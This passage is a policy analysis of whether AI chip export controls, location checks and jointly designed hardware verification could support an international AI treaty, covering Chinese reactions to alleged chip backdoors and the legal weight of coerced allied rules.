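The promise to share control later has the least support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one possible form, in which parties agree on a common list of restricted destinations and exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority. The paper adds that it seems difficult to protect such an agreement against a country that later decides to break it. The United States would be especially hard to hold to the agreement because it would already have the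 registry, the auditors and the leverage over Nvidia. The proposals also give Washington little reason to share control, though it might do so if China accepted checks on its own chips in return, and states have sometimes turned imposed rules into shared ones.

### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines the engineering behind proposals such as Belfield's. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and for usefulness in different settings, including a multilateral treaty. The mechanisms a treaty most needs are generally the least mature, as a selection of the ratings shows.

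| Mechanism | What it does or would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Lets inspectors examine data centres and chip factories | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Records each chip's movements from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Location check in software | Bounds a chip's distance from a landmark server | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
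| Proof of training | Lets inspectors replay parts of a training run and compare them with the developer's log | Needs research |
| Guarantee processor | Monitors an AI chip's instructions and data from inside a tamper-proof case | Needs research |
| Multiparty approval | Stops a training run from starting until all required parties have signed | Speculative |

"Near-term" means that a mechanism needs more engineering but no fundamental research, while "needs research" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings reflect Ansari's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. A treaty would still have some tools, since Ansari rates both inspections and registries as a strong fit for one. The early stage of multiparty approval is more worrying for the plan to share control later, because this mechanism would build joint control into the hardware.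 Nobody has made a prototype, and designers have yet to settle who would hold the keys or what would happen if one party did not respond.

Ansari adopts an estimate that the critical on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If companies had begun in December 2026, the mechanisms would be in place between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects the allies' control of chip manufacturing to weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Even the fastest programme would probably finish too late if the pessimistic date is right, but the slowest would finish a year or more before the optimistic date.

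These dates are uncertain. The development estimate comes from a January 2024 CNAS report, where it covers making hardware secure enough against tampering. Ansari also applies it to proof of training, which depends on unsolved problems in cryptography as well. The closing dates are scenarios and could be wrong by years in either direction.

The window also matters more for compelling China than for reaching an agreement with it. The allies need their control of chip supply to put mechanisms into chips without China's consent. If China joined a treaty willingly, it could require the same mechanisms in chips from its own factories, regardless of TSMC's market share. O'Keefe partly recognized this, writing that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China became a member.

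### Where a chip is and what it computes

Chips could pass every location check while being used to train a model that a treaty forbids, and a foreign company could rent them over the internet without moving them. Conklin concedes that location data alone cannot fully determine end use, even for export control.

Avellar and Grunewald's audits of cloud companies would come closer. The company would estimate a customer's computing use by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about three times the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the chips would reach the same total if they spent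 the 90 days answering chatbot questions instead of training a model, and the figures would come from the cloud company's own records.

A treaty that restricted training would need more than this. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous on-site verification of how declared data centres use their chips. If inspectors could not be sure that chips were idle or doing permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off.

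Supporters can reply that inspectors must know where the chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a treaty needs to track every new chip into a monitored data centre and police what happens there. If the tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Seven of the eight treaty proposals it compares include a registry of chip locations, but only three include export controls on AI chips.

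Starting a chip registry early would help because each year without one adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

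This is the best reason to begin with export control, but it supports a broader registry than the American one. The registry in Huizenga's amendment would leave out chips in the United States and those that China makes for itself. Baker's earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), considers a treaty under which every party would report its advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organization. The Commerce Department's records could give that organization a useful start if other parties could check them.

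### Pressure on allies or consent

None of these proposals relies on threats to get allies to adopt chip security rules. CNAS wants American diplomats to coordinate standards with chip-producing allies, and warns that far-reaching export controls could alienate partner nations. Conklin proposes offering technical help. O'Keefe assumes the core members will cooperate, although some later enforcement could be coercive. Avellar and Grunewald rely on American jurisdiction over the chips, but think tracking chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation from other governments.

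Belfield assumes that the producing countries would consent and openly acknowledges that other states would be under pressure to join. Once the regime existed, they would have a reason to participate "whether they initially agreed with it or not", because they would want the chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, defends threats more directly, arguing that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring China into an agreement on the pace of AI development. That threat targets a rival and is meant to produce a bargain that binds both sides. The White House's AI Action Plan proposes pressure on allies, but to support export controls rather than a treaty.

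Belfield and O'Keefe wrote in 2024, when allied cooperation on chip controls still looked largely voluntary. The MATCH Act's deadline and the European protests of 2026 make it harder to assume that a core group of allies would join willingly. If Washington had to threaten the Netherlands or Japan into joining, even the founding members would have a grievance about how the regime began, and the United States would have more reason to keep control of the regime in case they tried to leave.

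## The view that they would remain American instruments

Governments outside the alliance would have even less say in such a regime than allies that joined under pressure. Chinese officials, American technology lobbyists and some Washington analysts all warn that foreign governments could see chip security rules as instruments of American control. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a CSIS analysis of the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, warns that built-in enforcement features could turn American chips into "tools of extraterritorial regulation rather than neutral infrastructure".

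The argument starts with American control of the rules. The Act's sponsors want to keep chips out of China, and the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, keep the records and grant the waivers. All of this would still be true if an ally copied the rule under threat. The ally's agreement would not show that it thought the rule was sound, because it would have had to agree anyway.

Washington could also repeat the threat later. Suppose Dutch officials ran the landmark servers and found an Indian company's chips where they should be, while the Commerce Department insisted that some were missing. An Indian diplomat who remembered that the Netherlands had adopted the rule under American threat might wonder whether the Dutch would stand by their finding.

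### The H20 dispute

China gave an early sign of its reaction in July 2025, when no law yet required chip tracking. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to enter or control a device. The Trump administration had reversed its restrictions on the H20 only weeks before.

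In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator relied on American sources. It said that lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It then invoked three Chinese laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

None of this showed that the H20 contained a backdoor. A lawmaker who demands tracking presumably believes that the chips lack it, and an expert can call a technology mature without meaning that Nvidia has secretly installed it. The regulator's statement cited no tests of its own. But the episode showed how easily Chinese officials could present an American anti-smuggling proposal as evidence of sabotage. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier, and Congress had not voted on it.

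An Nvidia spokesperson denied the allegation the same week, telling the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that the company's chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Nvidia added in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips should not have them either, a message to American policymakers as well as to Beijing. The denial could not settle the matter, since a company that had hidden a backdoor would say the same thing.

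Chinese state media soon tied the allegation to the bill. Durdu (2025), a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, discussed the two together in mid-August. Two days later, CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025) said that tracking mechanisms had reportedly already been found in some American exports. Reuters had reported that week that American authorities were secretly placing trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Those trackers were separate devices, not functions of the chip, but they make Chinese suspicion harder to dismiss as invention.

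### What China bought afterwards

If the regulator's fear was sincere, Chinese purchases should reflect it, and at first they did. In August 2025 the authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm.

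The later record on the more powerful H200 fits less well. Washington began considering licences for that chip case by case in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that an American export official told Congress at the end of February that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China. Beijing was holding back purchases, and in July it prepared to let a few companies buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, cited analysts who attributed this policy to China's drive for self-sufficiency and its shortage of computing power for training. Their explanation did not include backdoors.

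The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China. Keeping the chips abroad would protect the home market for Chinese chipmakers, and perhaps mainland networks too, but it would not protect ByteDance from a remote shutdown.

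AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October. Such a buyer would probably avoid American hardware if Chinese institutions generally believed that Washington could switch it off. However, one university's purchase is not national policy, and the 2025 summons concerned a different chip.

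Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong at the time because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

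Industrial policy explains this record better than fear of backdoors does. Beijing lets in American chips when its companies run short and restricts them to protect domestic suppliers. The security concern may still be real for government systems, where the 2025 guidance was strictest. The summons may also have been a bargaining move, but the main evidence for that is its timing, just after Washington had reopened sales and while it was presenting them as a concession.

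These motives would matter in a treaty negotiation. If Chinese officials truly fear a backdoor, inspecting the mechanism and sharing control of it might reassure them. If they mainly want to build up Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, even a neutral mechanism would not persuade them to buy more from Nvidia, though they might accept the same mechanism in Chinese chips. If they are bargaining, they might want fewer export controls in return for accepting the mechanism, and they would have reason to keep calling it unsafe until they got that concession.

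### Official complaints and new Chinese law

Official Chinese statements in 2026 focused on trade. In April, the Commerce Ministry warned that the MATCH Act and other bills would disrupt semiconductor supply chains (Xinhua, *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests*, 2026). In May, on the morning President Trump arrived for a summit, the foreign ministry complained of "malicious blocking and suppression" (The Next Web, *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*). In June, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls*, 2026).

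These officials objected to being denied technology, and better verification would not resolve that complaint. A treaty might give China an equal share in running the location checks and still leave it unable to buy the best chips. Beijing could then accept the checks as accurate while rejecting the regime as a whole.

China has also passed rules that could let it penalize companies for following chip security rules it objects to. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two regulations that took effect in April, one of which adds to Beijing's powers to retaliate against foreign companies that carry out foreign sanctions and similar measures. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that the Justice Ministry can investigate and designate measures it considers improper. If the ministry designated an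 allied chip security rule, a Dutch or Japanese company could face penalties in China for obeying its own country's law.

The same regulation claims Chinese jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China, extending Beijing's existing extraterritorial controls.

### How Chinese state media describe the Dutch

Chinese coverage of the Netherlands suggests how Beijing might describe an ally's chip security rule. *Dutch lobbying against MATCH Act shows pushback on US long-arm jurisdiction* (Chu, 2026), a Global Times article, presented the country as at risk of "falling victim" to American power. It quoted Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, as saying that the Dutch had yielded to American demands before and were now resisting an "outrageous" one. Cui added that Washington was enlisting allies to hold back China's technological development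 regardless of the harm to those allies, and urged the European Union to respond jointly.

On this account, the Dutch controls of 2023 were a surrender. A chip security rule that the Netherlands adopted to meet a deadline would almost certainly be described the same way. The articles are meant to encourage Europeans to resist, so they probably exaggerate how little choice the Dutch had. But they also credit the Dutch for refusing. If European governments turned down an American rule and later wrote their own, Chinese officials would find it harder to call the European rule American.

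Some Chinese commentary concerns other countries that buy chips. In May 2025 Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told the Global Times that American chip restrictions "curb other countries' autonomy in choosing alternative technologies". Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes Washington as tightening access to chips while exporting complete packages of technology, infrastructure "and even security standards". A government that accepted this description would see a location check as part of an American sales package and ask what American interest it served.

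### American companies and the appeal of neutral suppliers

TechNet, a lobby group for American technology companies, makes a similar prediction for different reasons. It argues that foreign governments could read the Chip Security Act as giving Washington "ongoing technical visibility into systems operating inside their borders". TechNet expects this perception to provoke laws that favour local suppliers or restrict American technology, even if nobody collected user data.

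Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another American trade group, wrote in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". He also objected that the version of the bill then before the House committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what tasks a chip performs. Workload verification is the addition that would make the American rule most useful for a treaty on AI training, but it could also make the rule hardest for foreign buyers to accept while Washington ran it alone.

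Both groups speak for companies that would have to comply with the Act and could lose sales because of it, and both would prefer Congress to spend more on ordinary enforcement. This gives them a reason to exaggerate foreign distrust, but their companies also talk to foreign customers every day and may hear complaints that officials do not. Flynn predicts a loss of sociological legitimacy but does not concede any normative fault, and he calls the allies' existing worries about American technology "unfounded".

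CSIS, which does not sell chips, makes much the same market argument. It expects suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to gain because buyers may see their products as "less politically encumbered", even if they are no better. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because they worried about American control through the aircraft's software. They also had other reasons, including rising costs, so the example does not show how much distrust alone mattered.

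The structure of the chip industry also counts against the prediction. Buyers might regard a new European designer as neutral, but TSMC would probably make its chips on American equipment, so the Foreign Direct Product Rule could still apply to them. Only a supplier that avoided American technology could offer legal independence, and the companies trying hardest to do so are Chinese.

### The supporters' reply

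Supporters of the Act answer that a location check does too little to deserve this suspicion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from an American advocacy group, says that the software would be transparent and under the control of the chip's owner. It would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. It could not read data, detect which model a chip was training, slow the chip down or switch it off. The chip company would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

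Most of this is persuasive as a description of the technique. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark server gets a signed reply within 0.8 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 160 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 80 kilometres, or about 50 miles, of the server. The measurement itself reveals nothing about the chip's work.

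The fact sheet is less reliable on the law. It says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that they are not required. Its assurance that the data would stay with companies also fits poorly with Huizenga's later text, which provides for a government record of chips abroad.

Even a perfect version of this reply would address only what the check can detect. A third state would also want to know who could change the check, who would interpret its results and who would be exempt. Suppose a chip in Abu Dhabi takes ten times as long to respond as it should. It might be in another country or on a slow connection, and the delay alone does not show which. Somebody has to decide whether to investigate, accept an explanation or stop further sales. Under the American rule, the Commerce Department could make that decision, and the Emirati government would have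 no vote. Emirati inspectors also could not run the same check on chips in Texas.

If independent engineers could read the software, they could notice when an update added a new function, so Washington could not easily expand the check in secret. But it could still expand it openly, and an Emirati company that refused the update might lose its next shipment of chips.

Washington can also change its terms quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most countries, including India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration withdrew the limits in May, just before companies would have had to comply. Buyers probably welcomed the reversal, but neither administration needed their agreement.

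### What non-aligned and chip-buying states might think

American critics of the Act often attribute objections to foreign governments, but TechNet and Flynn do not name any government that has objected to location checks. China's position does not establish what India, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates think, and the evidence about those three governments is less direct.

UN votes give some sense of how governments view export controls in general. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in the "peaceful uses" of technology, which urged states to drop restrictions on peaceful trade that conflict with their international obligations. More states voted for it than against, but the supporters made up less than half of the UN's membership, and the United States and most of its allies opposed it. The resolution was not binding,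 and the vote came before the American chip controls of October 2022. The vote showed that many governments were unhappy with supplier countries' restrictions, but not that they would reject a particular method of verification.

India spent decades criticizing supplier groups for denying it technology, then joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, which suggests that helping to make the rules may matter more to India than who first wrote them. It has also signed the Pax Silica declaration. But India, like Brazil, Canada and the European Union, has begun to reduce its dependence on both American and Chinese technology, according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). Governments that want independence from both powers would have little use for a Chinese alternative to American tracking, and might prefer a body that neither country controlled.

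The Gulf buyers have been more accommodating. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and accept security conditions in a deal with Microsoft that the American and Emirati governments backed. The deal shows what the Emirates will accept in return for American technology, but not whether they would believe American data in a dispute over who had broken a treaty, when the United States would be making the accusation and controlling the evidence.

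Nvidia made the conditions stricter in November 2026, when it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). One complaint in the report was that this would "definitely hurt business", which is a commercial objection rather than one about who should judge compliance with a treaty.

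## The view that verification must be designed jointly from the start

Some researchers conclude that the parties to a treaty will need different equipment from the kind used for export control, because they would have to satisfy one another and not only Washington. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make this case in the most detail in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They write that a device that enforces one country's export controls "need not be internationally trustworthy". Rival governments could rely on a shared device for long only if they all trusted it, which affects who designs it, who makes it and who may change it.

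In a location check, for example, the chip signs its reply with its device key, and the United States can believe the reply if it trusts Nvidia to have kept that key secret. A Chinese inspector checking chips in Texas would have to wonder whether an American agency had kept copies of the keys. A computer with a copy could keep answering from Texas after the chip had been moved to a secret data centre. The American and Chinese checks could use identical software, landmark servers and timing.

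Aarne and Petrie allow for export control as a starting point, and Aarne helped write the CNAS report recommending that governments get security features into chips early. Aarne and Petrie's own report is the last part of a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), sketches a path that begins with commercial security features and American export rules. If a crisis pushed governments into an agreement before anything better existed, they might rely on those early systems for a while. But the researchers expect governments to replace the early hardware with a design they have all approved, because worries about hidden attacks would grow the longer governments depended on the early hardware.

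### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a security system that lets the owner of an AI chip prove how the chip has been used without revealing the owner's models or data. A small computer called the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read, encrypt and sign what passes in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds the processor and the AI chip and detects attempts to open it.

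If a treaty capped the number of operations in a training run, each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations. The processors would combine their signed counts across thousands of chips. An inspector would receive a signed statement that the total was below the cap, but would not see the exact total or the model.

If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the study, think an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past work. Promises about future work require the self-disabling kind, because an owner who has decided to break the treaty openly will not mind leaving evidence.

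The processor would accept new rules only if they were signed by designated parties, which could range from the chip's owner to a group of states. Designers could also make the chip stop working unless it received an approved update about every three months. If only the United States could sign the updates, this feature would come close to the remote shutdown that foreign buyers fear, but if several states had to sign, it would be a form of joint control.

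Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and perhaps 20% with strong political backing.

### Three routes to a design that rivals trust

The cheapest and fastest option is to have reviewers from several countries examine an existing design. Companies already sell security modules and tamper-resistant cases, so the reviewers could study the plans and ask the designers to justify each choice. They might find that the security functions depend so heavily on the manufacturer's own processors that no other company could copy them. Commercial designers also prepare for weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence agency, and they work under pressure to release the next chip.

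Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes designs for a security chip, avoid some of these problems. But reviewers can miss a subtle weakness in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two encryption standards. A very suspicious government might therefore refuse any design that a rival had drawn up first.

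That government might accept a new design that engineers from both sides had made together. The engineers would first agree which attacks the device must withstand. Anyone who proposed an odd component would have to explain why it was better than the alternatives, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure needs this treatment most, because engineers cannot prove a physical defence correct in the way they can sometimes prove software correct. They give no price or timetable. Joint design would probably be the slowest route, since the governments would be negotiating over engineering, and each would have to discuss attacks that its intelligence agencies might prefer to keep secret. There is also a risk that one side would notice a flaw in the design and not disclose it.

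Rival blocs that cannot work together could instead each make their own guarantee processor to a common specification, and every device would contain both. If the two processors gave different outputs, the device would lock, so a backdoor in only one of them would be of little use. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%.

The duplicate design works best with two blocs and becomes unwieldy with more. It also needs a mechanism to compare the outputs, protected in a way both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Even then, either bloc could disable the other's chips by making its own processor produce wrong outputs, so the parties would need a way to investigate repeated failures.

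Governments could combine these routes, for example by reviewing an existing processor and designing a new enclosure together.

Duplicate parts would let a country outside both blocs, such as India, trust the device without taking Washington's or Beijing's word, as long as it believed that the blocs were not colluding. This depends on the two makers being independent. If Japan built the second processor under threat from Washington, China would probably regard both processors as American. China might do the same if Japan consented freely but shared the American aim of keeping advanced chips out of China.

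### Checking the factory

A trusted design doesn't help if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body, the main member states or both to oversee production. Chipmaking machines could require the body's authorization to make any other design. Representatives of each major bloc would be in the factory at all times, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Customers would receive a random selection of the finished devices, so a saboteur could not send a bad batch to a chosen data centre.

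Inspectors would also pick a small random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, for much more thorough tests, including triggering the self-disabling mechanism and imaging some chips in detail. If an attacker has slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that inspectors select at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report wrongly describes this formula as the chance of selecting none, but its 63% detection figure is correct.

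The result depends heavily on how many devices the attacker needs.

| Compromised devices | Chance of selecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A state that wanted to train a large forbidden model would need many compromised devices and would run a serious risk of discovery, but a spy who wanted to copy one powerful model might need only one device, which sampling would almost certainly miss. The table also assumes that the tests always recognize a compromised device. If they recognized one only half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall to about 39%. Inspectors could compensate by testing more devices. With perfect tests, sampling three of every 1,000 devices would raise the chance of catching that batch from 63% to 95%.

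An ally that copied an American chip security rule would gain no right to send inspectors into the factory unless it negotiated one separately.

### Checks that rely less on the chip

Inspectors have no known way to examine an entire advanced chip without destroying it, so some researchers would leave the AI chip untrusted and monitor the cables around it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, Cankaya advises the field to put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. Each government would rely on its own simple computers, and both sides would have to trust only parts such as optical splitters, which are fused glass fibres that an inspector can check under a microscope.

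The system would work as follows.

1. The inspecting side puts network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world.
2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and finding different data that gives the same string is practically impossible. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, which commit the owner to a record without revealing it.
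3. A splitter sends the owner an identical copy of the taps' output. The owner recalculates the hashes to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else.
4. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random. The owner must feed the original data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three separate computer systems in the room re-run the work and check it against the treaty's rules. The owner, the inspecting side and a third party each supply one.
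6. The room releases a result only if the systems agree. To report a violation, it might release no more than the hashes of the suspicious data.

The compute-heavy re-running could take place on AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, trusted computer would give such a chip the inputs but withhold the owner's claimed answer, so a compromised chip could not fake a match.

This system would test what the chips had computed, which a location check does not do. A third state, such as India or Brazil, could supply the third computer system. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1%.

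Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the tapping device more fully. The two sides would generate any random numbers it needs through a digital coin flip that neither can rig. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Equipping and guarding every large data centre would cost far more.

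In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues also see better political prospects for equipment outside the chip. It does not need the newest manufacturing methods, so rivals could make it together in an older factory or test it afterwards. They think companies might design, build and deploy it in as little as several months of concentrated work, although reliable checks on data-centre computing as a whole would take a few years.

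Harack and colleagues instead propose checking at a neutral data centre, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect and guard it, and nothing could enter or leave without their agreement. Cankaya prefers to keep confidential data at the owner's site, even when it is encrypted. A neutral site would suit an owner who did not want a rival's computers in its building, but the owner would have to send its confidential data there. Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting would give a country much power over the others, especially if several countries had such sites. They also acknowledge that some security problems have no publicly known solution.

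*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a cruder check that requires physical access but no access to code. Inspectors would confirm that a group of, for example, 128 chips had fast connections within the group but only slow connections to anything outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. The paper calls it "a tall order" to build computers that both sides trust to re-run work. Cankaya's sealed room avoids the need for a jointly trusted computer by using several that each side trusts separately, though this means repeating the work.

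All these systems have to stop information from bypassing the monitored cables. An owner could try to send results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, but not eliminate them. The sealed room needs stricter protection because the inspecting side's machines would handle the owner's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model because the taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or read its much faster internal connections.

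A mismatch could come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit or a mistake in the checking software, so it would not prove cheating. If the inspecting side treated every error as a violation, the treaty would soon collapse, but if it accepted every excuse, the owner could cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the parties to test for common faults and agree on a procedure for investigating them. No one has yet tested a complete system of this kind against a hostile state.

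### Cooperation before trust

Joint design requires rivals to cooperate on sensitive engineering before they have any working verification. It would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in the most advanced AI development. The estimate allows one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones uncompetitive. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the others between August 2030 and late 2034. Governments would need additional time to agree on the design, because the estimate begins when the manufacturer starts work.

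Huizenga's amendment would produce an American rule within a year of enactment, and a supporter of export control could reasonably prefer that to a joint mechanism that may never be built. Petrie and Aarne wanted their own system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Only equipment added to existing chips could have come close to meeting that target. One option is to replace the card that connects a chip to the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of this for existing chips in under two years.

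American law could add to the delay. Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so American engineers might need a licence to work privately with Chinese colleagues on a secure chip. Published research is generally exempt, which is a practical reason to develop the design openly.

The usual reply is that technical work can begin long before a treaty. Harack and colleagues point out that engineers started developing inspection equipment years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilot programmes at AI companies and contests in which outsiders try to defeat the proposed systems. Petrie and colleagues concede that their technology may arrive too late, but still think research is worthwhile, partly because even a few trusted devices could let rivals test each other's models.

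This reply is more convincing for network taps than for sealed enclosures. With taps, each government can develop and test its own computers, and the two sides need to agree only on the splitters, the wiring and the format of the records. With an enclosure, both sides have to trust the same device, unless they nest one enclosure inside another.

A project can also start early and still be one country's work. If American engineers finish a device before any Chinese engineer has seen the plans, China will be reviewing a rival's design and will be suspicious of it. China would have more reason to trust the device if Chinese engineers could change the specification before it was final. Brazil or India might want the same opportunity, since a system settled by Washington and Beijing alone could seem to them to be imposed by two great powers.

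A threat with a short deadline would make such openness difficult. If Congress gave allies 150 days to adopt a chip security rule, as the MATCH Act would for controls on chipmaking machines, they would have little choice but to copy specifications the Commerce Department had already written. They would not have time to rewrite them with Chinese or Indian engineers, even if Washington allowed it.

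## Whether pressure in the making of a rule counts against it later

An ally that had to copy an American specification in a hurry could still end up with a rule that works well. Suppose Congress gives allies 150 days to adopt a chip security rule, and the Netherlands issues one on day 149. Dutch inspectors run it competently for several years. The parties to a new AI treaty then ask India and China to accept Dutch records as evidence of where chips are. Treaty verification could be built on export controls like this one only if India and China gave more weight to the rule's performance than to its origin.

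### Threats that make a treaty void

Only a few kinds of threat invalidate an agreement under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, deals with coercion in two articles. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the state's representative, for example by blackmailing the minister who signs. Article 52, as reproduced by AALCO, a legal organization of Asian and African governments, makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by "the threat or use of force" in violation of the UN Charter. Neither article covers a threat to withhold chips or to take over the licensing of Dutch machines.

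Nineteen states at the Vienna conference, including India, wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments feared that any state could then disown a treaty it had made with a stronger partner. The nineteen settled for a separate statement, the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which "solemnly condemns" such pressure but does not make the resulting treaty void. A United Nations letter of October 1969 records that the conference asked the Secretary-General to bring the declaration to the attention of the main UN bodies. A year later the General Assembly recalled a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at a state's political independence or territorial integrity. A threat meant to change one export rule would be hard to fit under that description.

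Even if Article 52 covered more kinds of pressure, it would not directly affect the Dutch rule, because the Convention applies to agreements between states and the rule would be a national regulation. If India later signed a treaty that relied on Dutch records, its signature would be a separate act of consent, so lawyers would look at any pressure on India rather than the pressure on the Netherlands.

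The Convention does treat forced consent as harder to repair than other defects. Under Article 45, a state that discovers fraud or bribery behind a treaty loses the right to object if it carries on as though the treaty were valid. Article 45 does not apply to Articles 51 and 52, so a state can still object to a treaty made under threat of force after following it for years. Economic pressure does not void a treaty, so the Dutch would have no such lasting objection.

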